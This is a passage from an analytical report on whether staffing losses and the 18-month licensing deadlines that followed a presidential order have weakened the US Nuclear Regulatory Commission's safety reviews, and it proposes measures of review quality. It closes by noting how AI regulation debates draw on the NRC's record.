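Most of this is evidence of pressure. Commissioners know that the President can fire them, the White House sees their rules before the public does, and one commissioner has warned the Senate about schedules. None of it shows that the NRC approved something it would otherwise have refused.

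The order has changed safety policy. For example, it directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burden in its security requirements, and in 2026 the agency moved to phase out its role in mock attacks on nuclear plants and let the owners run the exercises. Marzano saw a conflict of interest and thought the plan needed more legal analysis, because a 2005 law requires the Commission to conduct these tests. The change may be unwise or even unlawful, but the agency made it openly, and it doesn't concern whether a particular reactor is safe enough to license.

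No public evidence shows that political or schedule pressure has changed the NRC's safety finding on any particular reactor. The commissioners who complained about pressure named no such case, and neither did the former chairs.

The absence of reported distortions is reassuring only to the extent that a distorted decision would be likely to come to light. Suppose, with made-up figures, that pressure had distorted 1 decision in 10, and that the public would have heard about 1 in 5 of the distorted ones by now. Besides the three construction permits, the NRC renewed 18 operating licences in the year after the order. The chance of hearing about no distorted decision among these 21 would be about 65%. The absence of reports is therefore consistent with the checks working, but it is also roughly what one would expect if they had failed in two cases.

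The ACRS read the Clinch River application, questioned the company, publicly listed the unresolved issues and still supported the permit. If the new rule takes effect, the ACRS will examine licence renewals this way only when the commissioners ask it to.

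## Whether the NRC still has the people to do the reviews

The outside checks depend on the quality of the staff's work, because the ACRS, the judges and the commissioners mostly examine analyses that staff engineers have done. In January 2025 the NRC employed 2,885 people outside its inspector general's office, 199 more than three years earlier, according to the NRC's *August Senate EPW Request* (2025), a set of answers to senators. By 4 April 2026, 569 people had left, equal to one in five of the January 2025 staff.

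The slides for the NRC's *Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Briefing* (2026) give the reasons for these departures, counting permanent and temporary staff together:

| Reason | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 4 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | 117 | 195 | 144 |
| Resignation | 57 | 160 | 31 |
| Transfer to another agency | 55 | 9 | 2 |
| Dismissal or end of appointment | 14 | 22 | 5 |
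| Death | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 249 | 387 | 182 |

Resignations from the NRC nearly tripled in 2025. Transfers almost stopped, probably because a federal hiring freeze left people few places to transfer to. The freeze also kept the agency from replacing most of those who left. Among permanent staff alone, 510 people left and 59 joined in the 16 months to 19 April 2026, as Jennifer Golder, the agency's head of human resources, told the commissioners at the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026).

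These losses are nearly as large as the cut of more than 700 staff that Shirley Jackson warned the Senate against in 1998, and they came while the agency was rewriting many of its rules.

The figure for early 2026 is a little inflated because it includes people who agreed to leave in 2025. That year, 112 employees accepted deferred resignation, a government-wide offer that let them stop work but stay on the payroll until an agreed date. About 63 of them came off the payroll at the turn of the year, so most of the group counts towards 2026, according to Golder. Without those 63, about 120 people left in three months, still nearly twice the 2024 rate.

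Departures have since slowed. The NRC lost 289 people and hired 17 between October 2025 and March 2026, then lost 68 and hired 55 between April and June. Over the nine months, it lost 357 people and hired 72. About 50 summer interns started between April and June. If the 55 hires include them, the NRC hired only about five other people in those three months.

### Which offices are short

The NRC measures its workforce in full-time equivalents, each equal to one person working full time for a year. The work it recorded in the four weeks to 16 May 2026, multiplied by 13, gives an annual rate that can be compared with the budget. A reorganisation in June moved people between offices, which makes later figures hard to compare.

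| Office | Budget for 2026 | Annual rate in spring 2026 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which handles reactor licensing | 522 | 469 | 10% |
| The four regional offices, where most inspectors work | 672 | 566 | 16% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Research | 177 | 147 | 17% |
| ACRS and its support staff | 24 | 18 | 23% |
| Whole agency | 2,802 | 2,324 | 17% |

The licensing office was better staffed than the agency as a whole, which fits the NRC's statement that it has moved people to higher-priority work. The regions, the researchers and the ACRS had larger staffing gaps. NRC researchers did the hand calculations that helped settle the NuScale boron dispute, so a shortage there can weaken a licence review even if the licensing office has enough people. From April to June the research office started no large projects and finished none, although a single quarter is weak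 evidence.

The NRC's immediate limit is finding and training people, not money. FedScoop describes the White House's 2027 budget as a cut of 196 posts, or 7%, but it would still fund 2,606 full-time equivalents, about 280 more than the agency was using in the spring.

### The posts that emptied

The NRC gave senators a list of the jobs held by the 112 people who took deferred resignation. Seven were senior resident inspectors, who work full time at a particular plant, and six of them worked in the region that covers the Southeast. The licensing office lost about two dozen people, including five senior project managers. By the end of July 2025, the office had hired six people, four of them engineers.

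The research office lost its senior technical adviser for civil and structural engineering. The loss matters because the NRC still has to judge the new steel-and-concrete walls at Clinch River, and a senior structural engineer pressed the objection to a similar wall in the AP1000 review. The list doesn't show how many other structural engineers remain, so the loss may be less serious than it looks.

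Every employee was eligible for the offer, and managers could not keep people in critical posts from taking it. The government was therefore shrinking the agency without regard to which skills it needed. An office that is short 10% of its staff overall can be short a much larger share in a single subject. If four people understand how boron behaves in a reactor and two of them retire, the office has lost half its experts on the subject and may have no one left to give an independent second opinion.

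Top managers left too, including the general counsel, who took deferred resignation. Golder said a wave of senior leaders had retired or gone to industry, creating a "knowledge vacuum" that put great pressure on teams and supervisors. Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the losses included many senior executives and subject experts. His colleague Matthew Marzano said the workforce was the smallest in well over a decade and called the trend "untenable" if the agency wanted both timely licensing and effective oversight.

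Even before 2025, a third of the NRC's employees were eligible to retire, double the government-wide average, according to FEDweek's *NRC Policies Aid Retention, but Long Process Hampers Recruitment, Says Report*.

### How long a replacement takes

The NRC now takes an average of 100 days to hire someone, down from 130 before the hiring freeze. Training takes longer, because most technical staff have to qualify for their posts through self-study, classes and supervised work, usually followed by an oral examination before a board. Inspectors who check that plants can account for their nuclear material may need more than two years to qualify. Managers can shorten the process for experienced recruits by confirming that they already have the knowledge.

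The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) covered 148 staff in posts that require a qualification. Most worked in three licensing divisions, including the one for advanced reactors, and the rest were security analysts in the regions. Auditors obtained proof of qualification for 100 of them. Another 41 were still in training, and managers could find no records for the remaining seven, all of whom had years of technical experience.

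The auditors chose these posts for their importance to risk, so the figures don't describe the whole agency. But in some of the divisions that matter most for licensing, more than a quarter of the sampled staff weren't yet qualified. Many were probably recruits from a 2023 campaign to hire 400 people. Trainees can help with a review, but somebody qualified has to supervise them, and the departures have left fewer people who can do that.

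Project Aim had made the problem harder to see by cutting many of the coordinators who tracked new employees' training. The job passed to supervisors, who kept records in spreadsheets, shared folders and paper files. In May 2026 Golder said the NRC had brought the records together and standardised more than 80 qualification programmes. Managers should now be able to see where the gaps are, which they need to do before they can fill them.

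### Planning for departures

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Strategic Workforce Planning Process* (2022) found that the agency analysed its staffing needs inconsistently and used incomplete figures for departures. It also recommended counting people who leave for reasons other than retirement. In 2025, they made up half of all departures.

Nearly four years later, in August 2026, the NRC Office of the Inspector General still listed all three of its recommendations as open. The NRC had agreed with them and commissioned an outside evaluation, which it finished in April 2024. It had promised the new guidance on workload and departures for June 2025 but now aims to complete it by December 2026.

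The NRC also stopped preparing people to take over important posts when it most needed successors. Mike King, the agency's senior manager, told the commissioners in May that it had done no detailed succession planning for about 18 months because of the staff reductions and the reorganisation. He hoped to restart it by the end of September.

### What an 18-month deadline demands

If reviews took as many hours as before, the NRC would need more than twice as many people on each one to finish in 18 months instead of 42. The NRC expects future reviews to take fewer hours, and the fee caps show roughly how many. The team sizes below assume that each person works about 1,500 hours a year.

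| Review | Staff hours | People needed for 42 months | People needed for 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit, at the fee cap | 45,500 | 9 | 20 |
| Combined licence citing a certified design, at the fee cap | 58,000 | 11 | 26 |
| Combined licence with no earlier approvals, at the fee cap | 85,000 | 16 | 38 |
| Design certification, at the fee cap | 90,700 | 17 | 40 |
| Design certification, past average | 179,395 | 34 | 80 |

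A larger team for each review doesn't necessarily require a larger agency. If companies file four construction permit applications a year and each takes 45,500 hours to review, the NRC needs about 121 people whether it allows 18 months or 42. On the shorter schedule, each review has a larger team, but only six reviews are open at once instead of 14.

Under the deadline, the NRC can no longer spread the work over several years if six applications arrive together. If it has only three specialists in a subject, it also can't double every team, because all six reviews may need those three people in the same month. Losing one of them then does far more harm than the small drop in total staff would indicate.

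The NRC created an Office of Advanced Reactors in June 2026. In its first two weeks, the office's staff did the work of about 190 full-time employees. If two-thirds of them review applications (an invented share), they can provide about 190,000 hours a year. That would cover four construction permits a year at the fee-cap level, eleven at the 16,500 hours the staff estimated for Clinch River, or one design certification at the past average. Environmental specialists and lawyers in other offices add to this capacity, but whether the NRC has enough people depends much more on the hours each review takes than on the exact number of staff.

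The new-reactor workload was modest in mid-2026. The NRC listed eight applications under review at the end of June, and it has since decided two of them, Clinch River and Long Mott. The five filed since July 2025 were for a site permit, early construction work at Palisades in Michigan, renewal of the AP1000 certification, a university reactor and a plant to make medical isotopes. None of the five was for full permission to build or run a commercial power reactor.

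The NRC's upcoming reviews will be larger. Fermi America has applied in parts for a combined licence for four AP1000s in Texas, and the NRC estimates the review will cost $21.0 million. That matches the fee cap for a licence citing a certified design, so the review would need about 26 people for 18 months. Kemmerer, Clinch River and Long Mott will each need an operating licence, which would take about 60,000 hours to review based on the fee-cap figures. Doing all three reviews at once would occupy 80 people for 18 months.

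### The queue for existing reactors

The NRC's licensing work for existing reactors already shows some strain. Between the end of September 2025 and the end of June 2026, the number of licence amendment requests awaiting a decision rose from 192 to 310. Companies filed 358 requests in those nine months, and the NRC completed 244. A six-week government shutdown explains part of the growth, but the agency also fell behind in the last three months of that period, when it received 113 requests and completed 79.

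So far this has caused few missed deadlines. Of the amendments the NRC completed in that last quarter, 93.5% met the schedule it had given the company. But at 79 a quarter, 310 requests would take almost a year to clear, and the limit for each request is now 12 months. If the queue keeps growing, the NRC will have to work faster, add people or start missing the limit.

There are also signs that moving staff to urgent reviews delays other work. In late 2025 the NRC completed an amendment for a fuel facility eight months late, with the company's agreement, because of higher-priority licensing work. The agency named "staff constraints" as one reason for a three-week delay to another amendment in 2026. These are small cases, and a delay doesn't make a review less careful.

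### How the NRC is responding

EO 14300 called for staff cuts, but the NRC told senators in 2025 that it planned no forced layoffs. It would rely on voluntary departures and on moving staff to more important work, and it had dropped several low-priority tasks. Reassignment works best when the old and new jobs need similar skills. An engineer who reviews pumps at old plants can probably review pumps at a new one, but will need time to learn how a sodium-cooled core behaves.

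The NRC has also made its apprentice programme annual and planned for 30 people to start in July 2026, the largest class so far. Apprentices spend three months in training and then five months in each of three posts, so this class should finish around January 2028. Ten of the 23 graduates in the previous class went to the licensing office. If a similar share of the new class goes there, the office would gain 13 people.

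That is far too few to replace normal losses. Golder expects departures to return to about 7% a year, or roughly 160 people at the agency's present size. The NRC would have to hire about 445 people in a year, twice its rate from April to June, to reach the 2,606 full-time equivalents in the 2027 budget.

Staff can now skip 29 technical courses and eight refresher courses if they pass an exam. The questions come from the same bank as the ordinary course exams, so this seems a harmless way to avoid teaching people what they already know. The NRC says the change saved about 7,400 hours in fiscal 2025, which is a year's work for five people.

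Keeping experienced staff may matter more. In exit surveys, departing employees most often mentioned telework, stress and pay. King said that bonuses for senior staff were reaching legal limits on federal pay, and the NRC had just brought people back to the office under government policy. The agency has more control over stress, but an 18-month deadline and a smaller staff are unlikely to reduce it.

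### AI tools in the reviews

The NRC also hopes that artificial intelligence will save its reviewers time. Its main tool, SimplifAI, provides AI assistants, tailored to particular programmes, that help staff find information and draft text, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). In a licence review, such a tool could look up how earlier reviewers handled a similar valve, or draft a chapter of the safety evaluation report.

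The tool could save many hours, but not enough to meet the deadline by itself. If searching and drafting take up 40% of a review and the tool halves that time, an average certification would fall from 179,395 hours to about 143,500, and an 18-month review would need 64 people instead of 80. The fee cap is based on 90,700 hours, so most of the reduction would still have to come from elsewhere.

The NRC issued rules for staff use of generative AI in May 2025 and a new AI strategy that September. The inspector general's assessment doesn't include accuracy figures for SimplifAI or identify who checks its output. Accuracy and checking both matter, and the right check depends on the task. A reviewer can open a cited document and see whether it supports the point, but will find it harder to notice a relevant document the tool missed or a question left out of a well-written draft. Westinghouse's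 case for the AP1000 shield building could have been summarized clearly, but the review was valuable because an engineer asked for proof that the steel and concrete would act together.

A capable model might generate the request for that proof itself, and the NRC could test whether SimplifAI does. The flaws in the AP1000 and NuScale applications are public, so a model's training data may already include them. A fairer test would be to insert new errors into an application and compare how many the tool finds with how many experienced reviewers find without it. The NRC would need some of its remaining specialists to design the errors and judge the results, which would take them away from reviews for a few weeks.

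## How to measure whether faster licensing preserved safety

Core damage is so rare that testing the faster reviews by counting accidents at the reactors they approve would take centuries. Getting an answer sooner requires measuring the reviews themselves. The NRC publishes a great deal of data, but very little of it measures how good a licence review was.

### Why accident counts can't settle it soon

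In the earlier example of 100 reactors running for ten years, the chance of no core damage accidents is about 99% if each reactor's risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. If poor reviews have made that risk ten times higher, the chance is still about 90%.

A decade without accidents should therefore barely change anyone's mind. Someone who began by thinking the two levels of risk equally likely would end up 52% confident in the lower one. A single accident would instead make that person about 90% confident in the higher one, because an accident is nearly ten times as likely at that level. Even at the higher risk, the 100 reactors would have to run for 300 years to have a 95% chance of at least one accident.

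The three commercial plants that have received construction permits since the President's order would provide even less evidence, because they would have only six reactors in total. If all six ran for ten years at the higher risk, there would still be a 99.4% chance of no core damage.

Counts of less severe events have a similar problem. Every year the NRC reports to Congress on "abnormal occurrences", its term for the most significant events at the facilities it regulates. According to the Federal Register (2026), no event at a commercial nuclear power plant met the criteria in fiscal 2025. The count can't fall below zero, and it will rise only after something has gone badly wrong.

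### What the NRC measures now

| Measure | Recent figure | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations finished by their milestone date | 99% in fiscal 2025 | Speed |
| Share of the scheduled time that reviews used | 87% on average in fiscal 2025 | Speed |
| Reviews that stayed within their resource estimates | 98% in fiscal 2025 | Cost |
| RAIs on construction permits | None from April to June 2026 | Formal questions |
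| Baseline inspection work | 184,433 hours in 2025 | Effort at running plants |
| Inspection findings | 299 in 2025 | Problems that inspectors recorded at running plants |
| Reactors in the top performance category | 90 of 95 in 2025 | Safety at running plants, roughly |
| Accident precursors | 10 in 2024 | Near misses at running plants |

The three measures of speed and cost come from the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to September 2025. They are the only performance indicators for licensing work on operating reactors in the agency's budget request to Congress, and none of them would change if a reviewer overlooked a serious flaw.

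On-time percentages are imperfect measures of speed because the targets change. In 2025 the NRC shortened its milestone schedules by about 47% on average. From April to June 2026, it reported that 100% of the licence amendments it completed had met their milestones, although one had taken longer than the new 12-month limit. The agency counted that one as on time because it met the 24-month limit in force when the review began. This is fair to the reviewers, but it makes percentages from different years hard to compare.

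Fees are a poor guide to how much work a review took, so an outsider would need the number of hours worked. By the end of June 2026, the NRC had billed TVA $2.8 million for work on Clinch River through March, against a projected $9.35 million for the whole review. The gap doesn't show how much work was saved, because the agency had cut its hourly rate for advanced reactors from $318 to $148 in October 2025. If none of it went to contractors, $2.8 million would pay for about 8,800 hours at the old rate or 18,900 at the reduced rate.

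The RAI figures are also hard to interpret. Staff sent no new RAIs on construction permits, partly because the Clinch River and Long Mott reviews were both well advanced. They still sent 69 RAIs about operating reactors and 103 about fuel facilities in those three months, so they haven't stopped asking formal questions in general. According to the RAI table's notes, no early site permit application was under review, but the NRC had accepted one for Belews Creek in North Carolina in February, so the notes need checking too.

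Some measures of reform don't concern licensing reviews. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance counted 30 of 36 ADVANCE Act tasks complete by the end of November 2025, but many of those tasks were reports to Congress.

### The unfinished inspections of 2025

Inspection data could show whether faster licensing has harmed oversight of existing plants by drawing staff away from it. The NRC did not complete all of its planned reactor inspections in 2025. It graded its own inspection programme green on 12 of 17 measures, yellow on two and red on three (Aird 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*). One of the red grades was for completion of the baseline programme, the standard set of inspections for every plant.

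The NRC's explanation is the 43-day government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025. Aird, who heads the NRC branch that assesses reactors, doesn't consider the affected grades a sign of decline and expects them to return to green in 2026.

The explanation is plausible, because the shutdown took up nearly half of the last quarter and left little time to catch up. But the regional offices were also short of staff, and the shutdown makes it hard to tell how much that mattered. Whether the NRC finished its 2026 inspections would have been a good test, but it began using a revised programme on 1 July 2026. Engineering inspections, for example, now take place every three years and last 175 hours. Completing the revised programme would not show that the agency had enough staff for the old one.

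The number of inspection findings also fell sharply. The figures below are sums of the NRC's regional totals. The 2024 sum is 485, four fewer than the agency's national total.

| Finding | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low safety significance | 452 | 480 | 293 | 119 |
| More serious | 14 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Minor findings fell by 39% in 2025. If the shutdown had reduced them in proportion to its length, they would have fallen only from 480 to about 423. Late inspection reports may explain some of the rest of the drop, because the NRC counts a finding in the year it issues the report, and issuing reports was another measure rated red.

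A procedural change in May 2025 probably contributed too. The NRC widened a process for setting aside issues of very low significance, so that inspectors could also use it when it was unclear whether a plant had broken a rule. Plants may also have improved, or inspectors may have had less time to look. The totals don't separate these causes. On 30 April 2026 the agency changed its test for which minor problems to record, so later counts will be hard to compare with earlier ones.

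The more serious findings are better to track over time, because inspectors have less freedom to leave them out. But there are only five or six a year, so even a large change could be due to chance. The plants' overall grades are no better at detecting change, since the NRC (2026) put 90 of 95 reactors in the top category for 2025.

### Near misses

The NRC's most useful existing safety measure is its count of accident precursors, which are events or faults that raised the chance of core damage by at least 1 in a million. The agency's programme for identifying them has run since 1979, according to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004). According to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), analysts screened 165 event reports from plants for that year and studied 24 closely. Nine were precursors, and an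 inspection revealed a tenth.

The programme recorded 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period. Hunter found no upward trend and concluded that the NRC's oversight and licensing remained effective. The record is reassuring about the existing fleet, but it might not show a moderate decline in safety. With an average of 7.4 precursors a year, chance could plausibly explain any single-year count below about 13.

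The total also doesn't show changes in the kind of event. Faults in emergency diesel generators, which supply electricity when a plant loses outside power, caused 16 precursors in the three years through 2024, tying the record. Two of the 74 events account for about 65% of the total risk, so a year with few precursors isn't necessarily a safe one.

Fewer inspections could lower the number of precursors counted without making any plant safer. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 were based on NRC inspection findings. Analysts can sometimes assess a fault without a formal inspection finding, as they did for a generator failure at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. But an inspection had revealed that fault, and the plant had filed no event report for it, so without inspectors the analysts might never have learned of it.

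### Measures during a review

None of the NRC's current measures tests the quality of a licence review. The nine measures below, in three groups, would do so at least partly. The NRC has an opportunity to adopt similar ones because its staff were due in July 2026 to propose a process for periodically assessing its licensing work, as the ADVANCE Act requires.

| Measure | Where to find it | Baseline | Sign of erosion | How managers could game it |
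|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions at approval | Safety evaluation, permit conditions, ACRS letter | Three in NuScale's first design review, but no average | More questions whose answers could require rebuilding something | Merge several questions into one, or rename them as commitments |
| Staff dissents | Written objections that the NRC releases | The AP1000 and NuScale objections, but no yearly rate | Managers overrule objections without new evidence | Discourage people from writing them down |
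| ACRS disagreements | The committee's letters and minutes | The 2020 letters on NuScale | The NRC approves a design without answering the committee's technical point | Send drafts late, or give the committee fewer subjects |

The NRC should weight each open question by how hard it would be to act on a bad answer at the time the agency gets it, because a simple count would give a missing paragraph the same weight as an untested wall. The earlier table for Clinch River weights questions this way.

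The number of dissents is especially easy to misread because it can fall when reviewers become afraid to object. Suppose 10 engineers have serious doubts and half are willing to put them in writing, so the public sees five dissents. If fear reduces the willing share to one in ten, the public sees one, and the record appears to have improved by 80%. An anonymous staff survey would help distinguish satisfied reviewers from frightened ones. The quality of managers' replies to dissents also matters more than the number of dissents.

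The table omits RAI counts because the shift to audits has made them a poor guide to how demanding reviewers are. The NRC could solve this by logging every substantive question and its answer, whatever form the question took. The log would also show how long each side took to respond.

### Measures after approval

| Measure | Where to find it | Baseline | Sign of erosion | How companies or managers could game it |
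|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related design changes | Amendment requests, and the operating licence application compared with the permit application | The changes made at Vogtle, once someone sorts them | More changes that correct an analysis the staff had accepted | Describe a correction as an improvement |
| Construction defects | NRC construction inspections and company reports | None for these designs | Defects that trace back to something the review should have questioned | Inspect less, or record only larger defects |
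| Errors found later in safety evaluation reports | Later reviews, investigations and ACRS letters | None | The same kind of gap in several reports | Write shorter reports, with fewer claims to check |

The useful measure is how many design changes corrected a safety analysis that reviewers had already approved. Counting every change would hold ordinary construction experience against a company. Some of the many Vogtle amendments, for example, only adapted a test to the equipment on site.

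In March 2026 Westinghouse asked the NRC to renew the AP1000's certification and update the certified design to reflect the changes from Vogtle. This may make it easier to count the safety errors that a slow review missed, because independent engineers could sort those changes by cause. Without that count, critics could present every later correction at Kemmerer or Clinch River as proof that the review was rushed.

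Construction defects are better evidence of the quality of the builder's work than of the licensing review. They might indicate a poor review if a wall can't be built as drawn, but not if it was just poured badly. In February 2026, the NRC issued the first five manual chapters of a new construction inspection programme for advanced reactors. Inspectors could link defects to licensing by recording whether each one began in the design, in the factory or on site.

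A recent investigation gives an example of an error found later in a safety evaluation report. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2025 to March 2026 describes an amendment for certain plants. It covered valves that keep high-pressure reactor water out of weaker pipes. If the valves leak badly, the pipes can break and the reactor can lose cooling water outside its containment. The amendment appeared to let plants test the valves every six years instead of every two, and it dropped the leak tests required after the valves had operated and after cold shutdowns.

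Investigators found that the safety evaluation didn't adequately explain why the NRC had departed from positions it had held for decades. The staff had also failed to question the lack of risk information in the application, even though they regarded the valves as significant to risk. The investigators found no immediate safety problem and did not substantiate the original allegation that the NRC had abandoned its core damage frequency goal.

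This is a loss of assurance without evidence that the plant is unsafe. The investigators don't attribute it to a deadline. It came to light through an allegation, so we can't tell from it how many other evaluations have the same gap.

### Independent tests

| Measure | Where to find it | Baseline | Sign of erosion | How the NRC or its overseers could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviews of a random sample | A new programme with outside reviewers | The same test on reviews from before May 2025 | Reviewers now overlook significant questions more often | Choose easy cases, or tell the second team what the first one concluded |
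| Inspector general audits | Semiannual reports to Congress | Nine reports and 45 recommendations from April to September 2025 | Repeated findings that staff accepted weak evidence | Cut the office's budget, or steer it towards administrative subjects |
| Comparison with foreign reviews | Published decisions and questions from other regulators | Canada's review of the BWRX-300 | Another regulator finds a serious problem that NRC staff never raised | Share so much work that both regulators make the same mistake |

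The best of the nine measures would be to have a second team review a random sample of licence amendments, because this doesn't depend on anyone complaining. The NRC completed about 355 amendments for operating reactors in the year to June 2026, which is enough to sample from. Suppose reviewers overlooked a significant question in 10% of amendments before the order and now do so in 20%. The second team would need to review about 200 amendments from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level.

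If we assume each of the 400 second reviews takes 40 hours, they would take 16,000 hours in total, a year's work for about 11 people. At the NRC's current full rate of $337 an hour, they would cost about $5.4 million, about half of 1% of the agency's budget. The second team should not know which period an application came from, though they may be able to tell from the documents.

Only a few new-reactor reviews exist, so the second team would have to sample individual chapters of their safety evaluations. It could also estimate how many problems both teams missed. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the first team found 20 significant problems in an application. A second team, without seeing that list, found 15, including 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the problems, there were 25 in total. The first team missed five of these, and the second team found three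 of those five, so both teams missed two.

The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to miss subtle problems. The method also requires the second team to work from the application as it was before the company fixed anything.

The inspector general is already independent, but the number of audits and recommendations mostly reflects how active the office was. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported 45 recommendations to the NRC in the six months to September 2025. In the next six months it made none, and its only two reports on the NRC were the yearly audit of the agency's accounts and the yearly list of the agency's main challenges. Auditing soon picked up, and in June the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) made nine recommendations on cybersecurity inspections.

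None of the seven NRC audits in progress in March 2026 covered the safety review of a new reactor. The closest was an audit of how the agency handles requests to restart closed plants. Auditing one construction permit review, from the first draft to the final safety evaluation, would be much more useful than another count of recommendations.

The questions foreign regulators ask are more informative than their decisions, because two regulators can approve the same reactor for different reasons, and a refusal abroad may rest on a rule that America doesn't have. If Canadian reviewers demanded evidence about a joint in a BWRX-300 wall and the American record never mentions that joint, someone should find out why. There may be a good reason, such as an earlier topical report that already covered it.

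### A hypothetical permit

Permit H is an imaginary construction permit for two salt-cooled reactors. The NRC issues it in 16 months, uses 20% fewer hours than planned and sends no requests for additional information (RAIs). The review succeeds on all of the agency's present measures. Three years later, the scorecard shows the following invented results.

| Measure | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
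| Open questions | Five, one about the foundations | Some concern, because builders start with the foundations |
| Staff dissents | None | Little information without a staff survey |
| ACRS disagreements | The committee wanted valve tests before construction, and staff explained in writing why they could wait | Neutral |
| Design changes | 40, of which four corrected analyses that staff had accepted; the average after slower reviews was one | Strong concern |
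| Construction defects | 12, all from poor workmanship | Nothing against the review |
| Errors in the safety evaluation | One wrong figure that didn't affect the conclusion | Neutral |
| Second review | Significant questions missed in two of ten chapters, compared with one in ten for older reviews | Weak concern |
| Inspector general audit | None | No information |
| Foreign review | Another regulator asked how the foundations would behave in an earthquake, and NRC staff had not | Some concern |

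The second review is only weak evidence that the staff became less careful, because even equally careful staff would miss something in two or more of ten chapters about 26% of the time. The corrected analyses are stronger evidence. If slower reviews do average one, chance alone would produce four or more only about 2% of the time. The two concerns about foundations should count as one because they have the same cause.

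This review probably gave less assurance than the older ones. This doesn't show that the reactors are unsafe, because the company has corrected the four analyses. The deadline may not be to blame either, since a new kind of reactor might have needed as many corrections after a slow review. The NRC should still get an answer about the foundations before the company builds any further on them.

A scorecard with nine measures will also produce false alarms. If each measure has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the measures are independent, at least one false alarm will occur 37% of the time. The NRC, or whoever keeps the scorecard, should therefore publish the warning levels before the results come in, so that critics can't single out the worst result or supporters the best.

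### What could be known by 2028

The records for the first group of measures already exist for Kemmerer, Clinch River and Long Mott. The NRC expects to finish four more safety evaluations in 2027: early construction work at Palisades by March, the Belews Creek site by May, a research reactor at the University of Illinois by September and a medical isotope plant in New Mexico by October. That would bring the total to seven by 2028, though the four new cases are narrower in scope or smaller than a full power station.

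A second review of licence amendments that began in early 2027 could also produce results by then, as could an audit of one of the three permits. These would provide the best early evidence, and neither requires an operating reactor. But both would need money and experienced reviewers, and the NRC would have to let outsiders see its working papers.

By 2028, the revised inspection programme will have run for a full calendar year, so outsiders will be able to see whether the NRC completes its inspections in a year without a long shutdown. The precursor figures for 2027 should also be available if the NRC keeps to its present timing. It released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026. Both sets of data will describe the existing fleet.

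There will be much less evidence from construction. Neither TVA nor Dow has committed to a start date, so most of the early information about design changes and defects will probably come from Kemmerer. The operating licence reviews will be a better test of the permits, because staff will compare the finished designs with what they accepted earlier. Staff will also have to settle the questions they postponed, including whether TerraPower's containment is good enough.

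Other facts will emerge only when the reactors run. Operators will learn within months whether water circulates steadily through a BWRX-300 at low power, but learning how often a new valve sticks will take years, and learning how some materials age will take decades. At the existing fleet's rate, six reactors would produce four or five accident precursors in ten years. If their true rate were twice as high, a decade of operation would give only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the difference.

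## What each side of the AI debate takes from the nuclear case

AI policy advocates are already drawing lessons from the NRC, despite the limits of the data on it. They are arguing about pre-deployment approval, a rule that would bar developers from releasing (or in some versions training) an AI model until a reviewer has accepted evidence that it is safe enough. Most proposals cover only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Opponents say the NRC stifled a useful technology. Supporters treat it as a precedent and, since 2025, also as an example of how an approval agency can lose its independence.

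Some of the nuclear comparisons in this debate concern bombs. The National Interest (2025) starts from President Eisenhower's 1953 speech about atomic rivalry with the Soviet Union. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Comparisons with weapons are little help in deciding how to license a civilian product.

### The NRC as a warning

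At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator suggested the NRC as a model for regulating AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a great analogy". Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* called this a terrible idea, because the NRC had regulated nuclear power nearly to death. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said the same year that 50 years of precautionary regulation "did not work well for the technology it was invented for", according to Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Thinks Repeating This Nuclear Power Mistake Will Be Catastrophic*.

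The best version of this argument is about incentives. Everyone will blame a regulator for an accident at a dangerous reactor it approved, but few people will notice the electricity they never got because it delayed a safe one, so the regulator will delay too much. The Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC's Problem Isn't Caution, It's Architecture* gives an example. When the NRC has only three commissioners, the minimum for a decision, any one of them can block a decision indefinitely by not voting, with little harm to their reputation. But the example concerns commissioners' votes, while staff reviews took up most of the years that critics complain about.

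Politicians have blamed the NRC for delay many times, from the budget threat of 1998 to the current deadlines and fee caps. The agency has also been too lenient, if its inspector general was right about Davis-Besse.

The same record can support regulating AI. A passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, copied on a wiki page called *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, describes the view that regulation "fails in a predictable direction", preventing bad things and good things alike. It says that since the NRC began work in 1975, the United States has had no major nuclear accident, but also almost no new plants. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe might happily accept a regulator that fails this way. But both historical claims are wrong. Much of the core at Three Mile Island melted in 1979, and dozens of reactors that already had construction permits started up after 1975. This history,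 along with Davis-Besse, makes the direction of failure look less predictable than either side assumes.

### Licensed reactors that nobody built

NuScale's first design is a common example of the cost of regulation. A slide in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) contrasts the seven years and $500 million spent on the design with a goal of 18 months and $10 million. In 2018, NuScale forecast NRC fees equal to about a seventh of the $500 million. Most of the rest presumably went to the company's own engineering and testing, some of which it would have needed under any regulator.

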